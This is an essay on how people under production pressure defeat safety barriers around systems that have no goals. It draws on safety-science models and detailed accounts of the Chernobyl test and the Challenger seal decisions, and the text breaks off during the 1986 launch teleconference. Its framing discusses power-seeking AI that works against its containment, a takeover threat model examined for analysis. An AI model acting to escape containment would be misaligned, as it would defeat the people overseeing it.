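# Operator workarounds, normalization of deviance and the containment of AI systems without goals

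## The claim and the concepts needed to test it

Containment is whatever stands between a hazard and the things it could harm. It can be a physical barrier, such as the concrete around a reactor, a procedure, such as a rule that two pharmacists must sign for a dangerous drug, or a software setting that keeps a program from deleting files. Engineers know a good deal about how these barriers fail, such as when metal corrodes, a designer underestimates a load, or an operator turns the wrong valve. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) adds a possible failure that boilers and dams don't have, in which the contained system itself looks for a way out.

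Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts the damage a power-seeking AI system could do with the damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown, which "remains passive". Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would be, and it would work against the people who wanted to stop it. Carlsmith's worry is about systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. One could infer from his contrast that the failures of a system without goals ought to be easier to contain, because it won't probe the barriers around it.

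Perhaps they are, but the contrast concerns what a hazard does once it is loose and doesn't address how it got loose. A reactor has no goals, but people can decide to switch off its protection system, and sometimes they have reasons to.

### Filings, frogs and Romeo

In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, William James (1918) illustrated the difference between pressing on a barrier and looking for a way round it by comparing iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for as long as it is there, although the way round its edge is short. Romeo would also go straight to Juliet if nothing stood between them, but if a wall is built there, he climbs it or finds another route. James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog at the bottom of a vessel of water. If a jar is upturned over them,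 the bubbles lodge beneath the glass, while the frog explores until it finds the rim, then goes down and round it.

William James contrasted iron filings drawn to a magnet with a lover trying to reach his beloved. The filings follow a fixed path and may or may not arrive, depending on accident, while the lover keeps the same end and can vary his path indefinitely. James took this choice of means to an end as the mark of mind. The test can be used without his claim about mind, because it only involves blocking the usual route and watching whether another appears.

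By that test, a system is goalless if it does not route around obstacles, meaning that it does not find another way to the same end when something blocks it. A reactor core and a radiotherapy machine are both goalless, however much harm they can do. The line is not sharp, as James's own cases show. A frog whose only remaining central nervous system is the spinal cord will still wipe acid off its knee with the foot on that side. If the experimenter has cut off that foot, the stump moves uselessly, and then, after a pause, many frogs wipe the acid off with the other foot. So fairly simple machinery can pass a simple version of the test. It is probably best to call a system goalless with respect to a particular obstacle, because a program may retry a failed connection but not respond at all to a missing permission.

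### The argument

The claim runs as follows.

1. A goalless system does not search for gaps in its containment.
2. People who depend on the system's output, and who are under pressure to deliver it, do search for ways past whatever slows them down, and containment often slows them down.
3. So the people and the system together may defeat containment as a goal-directed system would.

Step 1 is close to true by definition. Step 2 is a factual claim about workplaces, and accident inquiries and safety research provide a lot of evidence on it. The conclusion doesn't follow as strictly as the word "so" implies, because a worker who gets past a guard wants the output, not the release of the hazard, and will normally stop once the job is done. A weaker conclusion is that barriers around goalless systems fail more often than their designers expect because people remove them. That could be true even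 if nothing about the pair resembles a goal.

We can reasonably apply James's test to an organization together with its machines. Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as agent-like systems, though he classes them as "human" because people make up their central part.

Production pressure is the push from schedules, costs, targets or competitors to deliver output. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe how this pressure gives an organization an incentive to reduce the friction that safety processes cause, and how the burden of proof gradually shifts to whoever argues for caution.

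A workaround is an informal way of getting work done that avoids a rule, check or device in the way. A bypass disables a particular safeguard, with or without permission. An office worker who wedges a fire door open to bring in deliveries has done both. Someone who writes a shared password on a note is using a workaround but not a bypass, because the password check still runs. A manager who signs a form so that technicians can disconnect an alarm for a week has authorized a bypass that is not a workaround.

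### Why people break safety rules

Safety specialists use "violation" to mean a deliberate departure from a rule, as distinct from a slip, memory lapse or mistake. The usual division of violations into routine, situational and exceptional comes from the psychologist James Reason. Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained it for managers in *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999).

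A routine violation has become the normal way of working in a group. Driving over the speed limit is the example that Ireland's Health and Safety Authority gives in *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*. People do this sort of thing to save time or effort, or because they find the rule too strict or out of date, or because nobody enforces it. Newcomers may not even know that it is a violation. (The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" covers one way of getting there, in which a departure from a safety standard comes to look acceptable because no disaster has followed.)

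A situational violation occurs when the conditions of a job, such as too few staff, too little time or missing equipment, make a rule hard to follow. HSA gives the example of a worker who leaves off protective equipment because it is uncomfortable in the circumstances. HSE describes a steel erector who fell 20 metres to his death on a site that had harnesses but nothing to attach them to.

Exceptional violations are rare. They happen when something has already gone wrong and a person decides to break a rule to deal with the new problem, knowing that this is risky. For example, a motorist whose engine overheats just past a motorway exit might reverse along the hard shoulder to reach it. HSE classes the Chernobyl operators' violations as exceptional.

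HSE says that most violations come from a wish to get the job done under the constraints people face, and that very few are sabotage. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore energy regulator, takes the same view in *Human factors* and treats sabotage as a disciplinary matter outside the classification. These are statements in guidance rather than measurements, but HSE does cite a study of the Dutch railways in which 95% of the workforce thought they could not finish work on time if they followed all the rules. The workers were giving an opinion and had some interest in the answer, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a careless few habitually break rules.

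HSE also lists design features that make violations more likely, such as uncomfortable protective equipment, software that seems slow to respond, and frequent false alarms. Several of these problems come from the safeguards themselves. If the list is right, the barriers most likely to be bypassed are those that get in the way most often, and they are not necessarily the least important.

The amount of searching varies a great deal. Someone improvising in an emergency is actively looking for a way through. In a routine violation, the search may have ended years ago, when one person found a shortcut that everyone since has copied. A newcomer who learns on the first day to skip a check isn't looking for a way around it, but the barrier is just as ineffective.

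### How practice drifts towards the limit

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, explained in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) how safe practice can decay without anyone deciding that it should. He started from the premise that no instruction settles everything, so a worker with a target to meet still has to choose how and when to act. He treated those choices as an adaptive search, guided by workload, cost, the risk of failure and the joy of exploring.

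Three boundaries limit the search. The firm fails economically beyond the first, and the work is more than people will bear beyond the second. The third is the limit of functionally acceptable performance, beyond which people may lose control of the process.

Practice moves around constantly within this space because conditions differ from day to day. Rasmussen compared this movement to the Brownian motion of molecules in a gas. The movement would have no overall direction without two pressures: workers discover ways of doing the job that take less effort, and managers press for ways that cost less. Saving effort moves practice away from overload and saving money moves it away from bankruptcy, so together they push it towards the limit of safe operation. An accident may happen if people cross that limit and cannot undo the step.

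Workers would presumably stop short of the limit if they could see it. Often they can't, because engineers give hazardous plants several overlapping defences so that no single failure does harm, which means that dropping one defence has no visible effect. Where the limit lies for one worker then depends on which defences people in other departments have already dropped, and nobody has the full list. Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People who were each trying to keep costs down in their own area made separate decisions about the ship's stability, truck loads, passenger numbers, docking and sailing times. Together, these decisions left the ferry in a state where a single act could cause an accident.

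Rasmussen thought safety campaigns push the other way only while they last. A wider safety margin may not help much, because people adapt to it and use it up. He put more hope in making the limit visible and letting people learn to cope near it.

Rasmussen's model is a picture without units or rates, so a manager cannot use it to work out how fast a plant is drifting or how close it is to the limit. Much of the support Rasmussen offers comes from inquiries after disasters, including Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and organizations that had disasters are not a fair sample of those under cost pressure. Still, the model adds a case between James's filings and his Romeo. In this case, nobody needs to be looking for a gap in the safeguards, because people can arrive at one by making small variations in their work and keeping the easy ones.

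Some accidents happen without drift or rule-breaking. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, traces them to two properties of the system. A system has interactive complexity when failures in its parts can combine in ways its designers and operators did not anticipate. It is tightly coupled when the process allows no delay and little substitution, so one failure quickly causes others. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, a university is complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Small failures in such a plant, each manageable alone, can together defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators, as four of them did at Three Mile Island in 1979. Perrow's typical "system accident" happens without production pressure or serious wrongdoing by anyone, though pressure multiplies the small failures that might combine. He did not count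 Chernobyl, or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, as true system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in both. Workarounds could therefore still explain those two accidents, but a true system accident would be evidence that containment can fail without workarounds.

### Four questions for any case

Whether a particular accident fits the claim depends on four questions.

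1. Who or what disabled the barrier?
2. Did they do it for the sake of output?
3. When something blocked one way, did anyone look for another?
4. Would the intact barrier have prevented the harm?

A barrier that rusted through does not fit the claim, because people did not defeat it. Output matters because people also defeat safeguards by accident. HSE describes a road tanker driver who had almost finished filling his vehicle when a telephone rang. He closed the valves, answered it, came back and drove off with the hose still attached, and about a tonne of material escaped. He had forgotten the hose, which does not resemble a search.

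We can apply James's test to people by asking whether they look for another way when the first is blocked. Suppose a worker props a gate open, and a supervisor then fits a lock. A worker who borrows the key is pursuing the same end by different means, whereas one who gives up was only taking advantage of a barrier that happened to give way.

The question about the intact barrier needs the most care, because a disabled barrier is not a cause if the harm would have happened anyway. If a boulder flattens a car and kills a driver who wasn't wearing a seat belt, the violation made no difference. This is easy to miss in industrial accidents because violations are so common. Rasmussen observed that in practice people never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by doing exactly that, and that an investigator will therefore easily find someone who broke a rule. If staff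 break some rule on nine shifts out of ten, an inquiry would find a breach before roughly nine accidents in ten even if the breaches had no effect. Perrow similarly criticizes inquiries that find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, when nobody has looked at the plants that had A and B but no accident.

Rasmussen thought that if someone had prevented the act that triggered an accident, a different act would very likely have triggered it at another time, because the defences had already decayed. This is a good reason to examine the barrier as well as the operator's last action. It also means that even if an intact barrier would have stopped this particular harm, it might not have stopped the next one.

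A case fully supports the claim only if people removed an effective barrier for the sake of output and tried another way when they met an obstacle. If they removed the barrier but never had to look for another way, the case shows that a goalless system can get out with human help, but not yet that the help works like a goal.

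## The Chernobyl turbine test, 1986

Early on 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. Thirty people died within weeks, two from the explosion and 28 from radiation sickness, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. The common explanation very closely fits the claim that people defeat containment. The European Nuclear Society, for example, blames an operating crew who "switched off safety systems so they could carry out a test".

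This explanation comes from the Soviet experts who described the accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in August 1986. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) found it plausible and, with those experts, wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. INSAG revised much of this account in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. That report draws on two Soviet reviews, one by a commission under N. A. Shteynberg that checked each of the operators' actions against the rules. According to INSAG-7, the crew had permission for several of the most famous bypasses, and those bypasses probably did not cause the accident.

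### What the test was for

A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps need electricity even if the station loses its outside supply. Backup diesel generators take time to start. A heavy turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam is cut off, and engineers wanted to know whether its generator could run the pumps in the meantime. Nuclear Engineering International describes the aim as shortening the time the pumps would be without power.

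The reactor's designers had made this arrangement part of the plant's defences, but the station put Unit 4 into service in December 1983 without testing it. A 1982 test on Unit 3 had already shown that the generator could not supply suitable current for long enough. Engineers modified the equipment and tried again in 1984 and 1985. They scheduled the next attempt for 25 April 1986, when Unit 4 would be powering down for maintenance. They planned to run the reactor at about 700 MW(th) (megawatts of heat), compared with its full output of 3,200.

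Shteynberg's commission saw nothing wrong with the idea of the test. It objected to treating the test as purely electrical, because the test changed the power supply to essential systems and interfered with the reactor's protection. However, the commission read the regulations as not requiring the plant's managers to ask the designers or the regulator for approval.

### How the reactor could run away

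Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK, in which water flows through about 1,660 fuel tubes set in a large stack of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. The water carries off heat and absorbs some of the neutrons. When the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so more are left to keep the chain reaction going.

Reactivity measures how far the chain reaction is from just sustaining itself. At zero reactivity the power is steady, and above zero it grows. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity divided by the change in the proportion of steam. If the void coefficient is positive, a rise in power makes more steam, which raises the power again.

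In an RBMK, the void coefficient depended on the state of the core. A fresh core held about 240 fixed neutron absorbers, and losing all its water would have slowed the reaction. Staff removed the absorbers as the fuel burned. Once a core had settled into regular refuelling, losing all its water would have added reactivity equal to four to five times β, the small fraction of neutrons that emerge with a delay. Operators can control a reactor only because of these delayed neutrons. When reactivity exceeds β, the reaction can grow without them, much faster than any control rod can move. Unit 4 had one fixed absorber left in April 1986. Shteynberg's commission traced the high coefficient to the designers' wish to get more energy out of each load of fuel, which made the reactor cheaper to run.

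Xenon poisoning was a separate problem. Fission produces iodine that decays into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. At steady power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. After a cut in power, the iodine made earlier keeps decaying into xenon, but there are fewer neutrons to destroy it. The xenon therefore builds up for hours and lowers the power further. Operators can compensate by withdrawing control rods.

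But they had to keep some rods in reserve. The operating reactivity margin (ORM) is the extra reactivity that would appear if operators withdrew every rod, measured in units of what one standard rod controls. An ORM of 15 meant roughly that the equivalent of 15 of the 211 rods was still in the core. The rules required 26 to 30 at full power. Below 26 the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to operate, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down at once. The computer that calculated the ORM was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

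The last hazard was in the control rods. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully out, this graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core and kept water out of the channel, so that reinserting the rod would reduce reactivity more. But it left 1.25 metres of water underneath. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity there rose before the absorbing part arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. The effect became known as the positive scram, a scram being an emergency shutdown.

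Rods already partly in the core had less of this effect, so the ORM determined whether the shutdown system worked. Soviet engineers calculated after the accident that with an ORM of about 30, a scram strongly reduced reactivity. With an ORM of 15, it removed less than one β in the first six seconds, and with 7 it added reactivity for the first eight. Withdrawing rods also made the void coefficient more positive, so it weakened two protections.

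### The delay, the fall in power and the explosion

The crew began reducing power at 01:06 on 25 April and reached half power before 04:00. At 14:00 they isolated the emergency core cooling system for the test. At about the same time the grid controller in Kiev asked the station to postpone, presumably because the grid needed the electricity. The reactor ran at around half power for another nine hours, with emergency cooling still blocked, until the crew resumed the reduction at 23:10.

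At 00:28, with the reactor at about 500 MW(th), the operator switched from one automatic control system to another, and the power fell to 30 MW(th), about 1% of full output. INSAG-1 called this an operator error, but the later reviews could not establish a cause. With xenon building up, the crew withdrew more rods to bring the power back. By 01:03 they had it steady at 200 MW(th), but they could not reach 700 MW(th). They decided to run the test anyway, and started two more pumps so that all eight were running.

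At 01:23:04 the operators closed the valves that fed steam to the turbine, leaving four of the pumps to run on the power it generated as it slowed. For about 36 seconds the recorders show nothing that required action. At 01:23:40 the engineer at the reactor controls pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons nobody has established. Three seconds later the power had passed 530 MW(th) and was still climbing fast. Nine seconds after the button was pressed, an alarm showed pressure rising in the space around the core, which meant that fuel tubes had burst. The control room log for 01:24 records severe shocks and control rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

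The shutdown itself most likely set off the surge. Xenon in the middle of the core had left the upper and lower halves running almost as separate reactors. As the rods came down, their graphite raised the reactivity of the lower half, where some of the fuel overheated and burst its tubes. Boiling then spread through the core, which had a strongly positive void coefficient. The space around the core could withstand the steam from only two broken tubes. When more broke, the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, which tore the remaining tubes apart and jammed the rods.

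This reconstruction is good but not certain. A study at the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, compared 13 explanations with the recorded data and found that only the rod effect was consistent with them. But three Soviet computer models gave peaks from 3.5 to about 80 times the initial power, and none reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed. The institute that designed the reactor argued that something besides the rods must have contributed, though it had an obvious interest in the answer. INSAG called the rods "probably" decisive. It also doubted that the exact trigger mattered much, because a pump failure or a single burst tube could have set off almost the same accident.

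### Which bypasses broke the rules, and which mattered

The table compares five charges from INSAG-1 with what INSAG-7 and the Soviet reviews printed with it concluded.

| What the crew did | Charge in 1986 | Was it forbidden? | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked emergency core cooling for about 11 hours | Breach of procedure | INSAG: no, with the chief engineer's approval. Shteynberg's commission: yes | Almost certainly not |
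| Blocked the automatic shutdown for loss of both turbines | This shutdown would have saved the reactor | No. Procedures required the block at low power | Probably not |
| Changed or left unset the steam-drum protections | Protection disabled | Pressure setting: no. Water-level setting: technically yes | Probably not |
| Ran the reactor below 700 MW(th) | Forbidden | No such limit existed | Probably yes |
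| Let the ORM fall below 15 | Breach of procedure | Yes | Yes, more than INSAG realized in 1986 |

The emergency cooling system floods the core with water if a large pipe breaks. Test plans had called for isolating it since 1984, and the chief engineer approved the step. The two reviews disagree about what the rules allowed because the rules were inconsistent. One document required the system to be ready whenever the cooling circuit was hot, and another let the chief engineer switch off its automatic start. Isolating the system made no difference to the accident, because the break was in the core and the sensors that would have started the system were in the pipe compartments. INSAG still criticized the crew for running at half power for so long without it, since those hours were not part of the test. This is the clearest case at Chernobyl of output taking priority over a safeguard, because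 the station kept supplying the grid while a safety system was out of service.

The turbine shutdown is the most instructive of the five. It would have inserted the control rods automatically when the second turbine stopped, and in 1986 INSAG thought this could have saved the reactor. It withdrew that claim after learning about the positive scram. The automatic signal would have inserted the same rods about half a minute earlier, with the core in much the same state, and might well have destroyed the reactor then.

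The crew lowered the pressure setting on the steam drums, which separate steam from water before the steam goes to the turbines. They were allowed to do this, and the setting protected the turbine rather than the reactor. They also failed to switch the drums' low-water shutdown from its looser setting to its stricter one. The water repeatedly dropped below the stricter level after 00:34, so the stricter setting would have shut the reactor down before the test began. However, Shteynberg's commission suspected that any emergency shutdown from about 00:30 onwards would have damaged the core, in which case this one would only have brought the accident forward. The commission said that further studies would have to confirm its suspicion.

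INSAG had taken the 700 MW limit from remarks that Soviet experts made in the week after the Vienna meeting. No design document or operating instruction contained it. The procedures even required operators to reduce power to 200–300 MW(th) after certain grid faults, and set no limit on how long they could stay there. Low power did make the reactor more dangerous, because a small rise in power then produced a large increase in steam. Shteynberg's commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, though nobody had done the calculations.

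The crew did break an important rule on the ORM. The required minimum was 15 rods, and later calculations gave a value of about 6 to 8 when the test began. The operators probably did not know the figure. They understood the minimum as a way of keeping power even across the core, and nobody had told them that the shutdown system depended on it. A low ORM did not trigger an alarm or automatic shutdown either.

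HSE's label for the Chernobyl violations, "exceptional", fits the last hour. But the ORM had also been below 15 the previous morning, when nothing was wrong, and the crew kept the reactor running for about six hours. (The computer was omitting 12 rods from its calculation at the time, so the true figure is unclear.) Staff at the Leningrad plant had run a reactor well below the limit before an accident there in 1975. Running below the limit looks more like a routine violation, though two instances are weak evidence of a habit.

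If the crew had obeyed the rule and shut down on the morning of 25 April, there would have been no test that night. It is less clear whether obeying it after the fall to 30 MW(th) would have prevented the accident, since that meant inserting the rods. Shteynberg's commission also described how a reactor could reach the same state without any violation. If a reactor at full power with an ORM of 26 reduced its power automatically after a fault, xenon could bring the ORM below 15 about an hour later, at 200–300 MW(th), and shutting down at that point could repeat the accident. This scenario comes close to a system accident in Perrow's sense, although Perrow himself did not consider Chernobyl one.

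### Changing the test on the spot

INSAG's strongest remaining criticism of the crew is that they went ahead with the test at 200 MW(th) when the plan called for 700. When they could not reach 700, they changed the plan themselves, while the core was in a condition that nobody had analysed. INSAG did not accept the lack of a rule against this as a justification. It argued that when a plan at a nuclear plant turns out not to work, the test should stop until someone has properly assessed the change. It also pointed out that with nearly all the control rods withdrawn, the crew could not have shut the reactor down quickly even if the rods had been sound.

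This is also where the crew came closest to passing James's test. When xenon kept them from running the test as planned, they kept the same end and found another way to it, first by withdrawing more rods and then by accepting a lower power. But nobody had put the xenon there as a safeguard. The one real safeguard they breached was the ORM limit, and they probably didn't know how far below it they were. They were persistent about the test, but there is little sign that they looked for ways around the reactor's protection.

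According to Shteynberg's commission, bonuses and penalties at Soviet nuclear plants encouraged staff to put planned production ahead of safety. The commission thought this contributed to the staff's persistence that night, along with a long habit of reaching the set goal regardless of the consequences. INSAG's list of wider causes included a regulator too weak to resist production pressure. Both are judgements about the Soviet system, and the commission does not connect its judgement to any particular order or conversation in the control room.

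The timing also suggests why the crew may have wanted to finish the test. Engineers had been trying to get this arrangement to work since 1982, the grid had already delayed them by nine hours, and the reactor was about to close for maintenance. Stopping would presumably have meant waiting for another shutdown. This is an inference from the circumstances, though, and the test would not have produced any electricity.

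### The defect the designers left in place

Engineers discovered the positive scram in late 1983 during start-up measurements at the Ignalina station in Lithuania and, according to Shteynberg's commission, at Chernobyl Unit 4. That December, the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that a scram after a cut to half power might add reactivity, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the chief designer's organization told the plants it planned to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 and keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. Even this limit would have allowed an ORM of three to five. It was never added to the operating instructions, and the rods were not changed.

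People apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and then, as INSAG put it, the matter was forgotten. INSAG called the long delay in correcting a known defect "reprehensible". The case has something in common with normalization of deviance, since engineers knew of a departure from the safety standards and lived with it for more than two years without a disaster. But they seem mostly to have stopped thinking about the defect, and there is no evidence that they kept reviewing it and accepting it each time.

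The Leningrad accident in 1975 had been an earlier warning. After it, a government commission called for calculations to check whether the shutdown system was adequate, and the Kurchatov Institute wanted a faster system. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel tube, and the Chernobyl operators never learned the real causes. The design also broke Soviet safety rules then in force, including one that required designers to prove the reactor safe if a rise in power could cause a further rise. The designers should have listed the breaches for the regulator to approve, but they had not.

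Some of these choices directly favoured output. The designers wrote that quickly inserting the rods after an emergency signal, the usual practice, was unacceptable because an RBMK would supply a large share of its grid. Their system lowered the power in steps for most faults and dropped all the rods only if the station lost power completely. They also had the operator switch the low-water protection instead of automating it. With automatic switching, the reactor would have shut down completely whenever certain other emergency systems operated, because the water then fell to the stricter level. Shteynberg's commission thought that when safety conflicted with keeping a unit running, the designers had usually chosen to keep it running and trusted the operator to make up for the reduced safety.

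This evidence of production pressure is stronger than any evidence about the crew's motives, but it concerns different people. The claim being tested is about people who bypass a working barrier, whereas the most important barrier at Chernobyl was already defective before the crew arrived for work.

### The operators' defence

Anatoly Dyatlov, the station's deputy chief engineer for operations, oversaw the test. A Soviet court sentenced him to ten years in prison for his part in it. He later disputed both IAEA reports. Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, argued that even the revised version described the accident inaccurately.

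Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that a common explanation of the eight pumps' effect was false, and that he had told the head of the IAEA so in 1987. According to that explanation, the high flow left the water entering the core close to boiling, so boiling began at the bottom and made the reactor unstable. INSAG-7 attributed the warm water to the low power and said that the high flow had reduced the steam in the core, but it agreed that boiling began at or near the bottom. The evidence published with INSAG-7 partly supports Dyatlov. Shteynberg's commission put the water at about 3°C below boiling, found steam only in the upper part of the core before the test, and thought the extra pumps had, if anything, held the surge back. But 3°C is a narrow margin, and the commission agreed that a small rise in power could have caused a great deal of boiling lower down.

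The case for the operators does not depend on Dyatlov, who had good reason to want the blame moved elsewhere. Soviet psychologists who studied the staff found them typical of the country's nuclear workers, so an unusually reckless crew is unlikely to explain the accident. A participant in the Soviet reappraisal told Nuclear Engineering International that freedom from outside criticism had led to self-confidence and "even arrogance" among those responsible for the design.

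INSAG took a position between the two. It moved much of the blame to the reactor's design and Soviet regulation, but still called critical actions of the operators "most ill judged". The crew can fairly be blamed for improvising with a reactor in a state they did not understand, but it is harder to fault them for expecting the shutdown button to work.

### Changes after the accident

Soviet engineers altered the remaining RBMK reactors to give a crew in the same position more protection. INSAG listed the changes from what it had been told by 1992 and did not claim to have checked the work. The engineers put 80 to 90 fixed absorbers back into each core and enriched the fuel to 2.4% to compensate, which made the void coefficient less positive. They raised the required ORM to between 43 and 48 rods, with shutdown at 30, and operators could now read the figure in the control room. New control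 rods left no column of water to displace at the bottom. Full insertion took 12 seconds instead of 18, and a separate set of 24 fast rods could act in under 2.5 seconds. The engineers also introduced the 700 MW limit that the crew had supposedly broken, which had not existed at the time of the test.

INSAG warned that the improvement from the new fuel would last only if the plants did not use the extra enrichment to keep fuel in the reactor for longer, because that would raise the void coefficient again. Rasmussen described the same danger, that people use up the added safety margin.

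The engineers also made bypasses harder. At Unit 4, operators could disable some protections by connecting wires across accessible terminals. Under the new rules, they could not bypass the emergency protection while the reactor was at power, and bypassing it required two keys. A second key can stop one person from acting alone, but it would do less to prevent a bypass that the procedures call for or the chief engineer has approved, as with the turbine-shutdown protection and the emergency cooling in 1986.

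## The Challenger launch, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, three months before the Chernobyl accident, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a seal in one of its booster rockets. Some engineers had known since 1977 that the seal had a design flaw, so, as at Chernobyl, the most important barrier was defective from the start. Soviet engineers seem mostly to have stopped thinking about their defective control rods, but people at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, kept reviewing the seals and concluding that the shuttle could fly.

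### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Thiokol built each booster's motor in steel segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. The rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the rim of the next, and engineers called this connection a field joint. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, each about 7 mm thick, ran round each joint to keep the burning gas in, and putty shielded them from the heat.

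In *The Cause of the Accident* (1986), the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) explained that the joint was designed to seal under pressure. At ignition, gas would push on the putty, which would compress the air in front of it and force the primary ring into the gap between the steel surfaces. If gas got past that ring, the secondary ring was supposed to seal in the same way. But the pressure also bent the surfaces apart. The gap began to widen at ignition and was fully open after 0.6 seconds, so the ring ideally had to seal within the first 0.2 seconds. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and a compressed ring at 75°F (24°C) was five times as responsive as one at 30°F (−1°C).

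Thiokol had expected pressure to tighten the joint, but a 1977 test using water pressure showed the opposite. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". *An Accident Rooted in History*, another chapter of the Commission's report, describes two more memos that Ray wrote in 1978 and 1979 and his branch chief signed. The first warned of catastrophic failure. The Commission could find no reply to either. Thiokol doubted the measurements, and in 1980 NASA judged the joint safe enough with larger rings and thicker shims.

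### How damage became acceptable

NASA graded the shuttle's parts by what would happen if they failed. "Criticality 1" meant that a failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and "1R" meant the same for a part with a backup. NASA first listed the field joint as 1R, while noting in the entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the pressure had risen. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall changed the listing to Criticality 1.

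NASA required a backup, so the joint now needed a waiver. Headquarters granted one in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA officials said in interviews that the waiver was issued so that flight could go ahead, but the man who signed it denied any connection. Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst combinations of dimensions. Problem reports continued to list the joint as 1R until after the accident.

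Meanwhile, inspectors were finding damage on boosters recovered from the sea. The nozzle joint in the table is a separate joint, where the exhaust nozzle meets the motor.

| Flight | What inspectors found | Reason for flying again |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion in flight: 1.3 mm gone from a primary ring in a field joint | The top-level review for the next flight did not cover it |
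| February 1984 | Erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint | Engineers predicted at most 2.3 mm of erosion, and a ring missing 2.4 mm had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Soot past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat damage to a secondary ring | Brief exposure to gas, and the secondary ring as backup |
| April 1985 | A primary nozzle ring that had never sealed and had lost 4.3 mm. The secondary had lost 0.8 mm | A stronger leak check would catch bad seals |

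The leak check helped to damage the rings it was meant to test. After assembling a joint, crews pumped air between the two rings to see whether it escaped. Putty could hide a leak at low pressure, so NASA and Thiokol raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure made holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could reach the rings through them. The Commission's list of damaged field joints includes one of the first nine flights and six of the 15 that followed the change to 200. (In its text, the Commission put the later share at "more than half", which does not match the list.) Witnesses from both organizations said they had known about this side effect but accepted it because they wanted to be sure that each primary ring could seal.

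The April 1985 damage worried people more than any before it. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint that July. Under Marshall's definition, an open problem with a critical part barred a launch until someone had resolved it or had good reason to conclude it would not occur on that flight. The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, not the field joint that later failed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had been wrong about one joint, it was suspect for the other. He replied that a primary ring had always sealed until then, and that the field joints were already getting the stronger leak check.

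Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He understood it to require him to present the latest data and show that the damage was still within past experience. Neither the senior official for space flight at headquarters nor the shuttle program manager in Houston knew about the constraint or the waivers. But Marshall and Thiokol did brief headquarters on the damage in detail in August 1985. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and also concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

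Some of Thiokol's engineers disagreed. Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in July that a field joint could fail in the same way, with loss of life. In October, another engineer began a report on the team looking for a solution with the word "HELP!", and complained that others in the company kept delaying it. In December, Marshall asked for the closure of problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem although the team had not solved it, and the engineer who drafted the request told the Commission that he had done so because he was asked to. Mulloy said he refused, but that staff recorded the problem as closed by mistake, which kept the constraint out of Challenger's readiness review. (The final entry was made eight days after the main review, so this may not be the whole explanation.)

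### The teleconference of 27 January

High crosswinds prevented a launch on 27 January, and NASA rescheduled it for the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard the forecast that afternoon and asked for a discussion. That evening they joined a telephone conference with Marshall staff in Alabama and Florida.

The Commission reconstructed the call from testimony in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*. Thiokol's engineers presented the history of erosion and tests showing that cold rings responded slowly. They emphasized the January 1985 flight, the coldest so far, when the rings had been at 53°F (12°C) and soot had turned the grease between them black. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. That limit was the lowest ring temperature at which they had flown. They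 had no evidence that the joint was safe at 53°F, and the January 1985 flight had suffered the worst leakage they had seen in a field joint.

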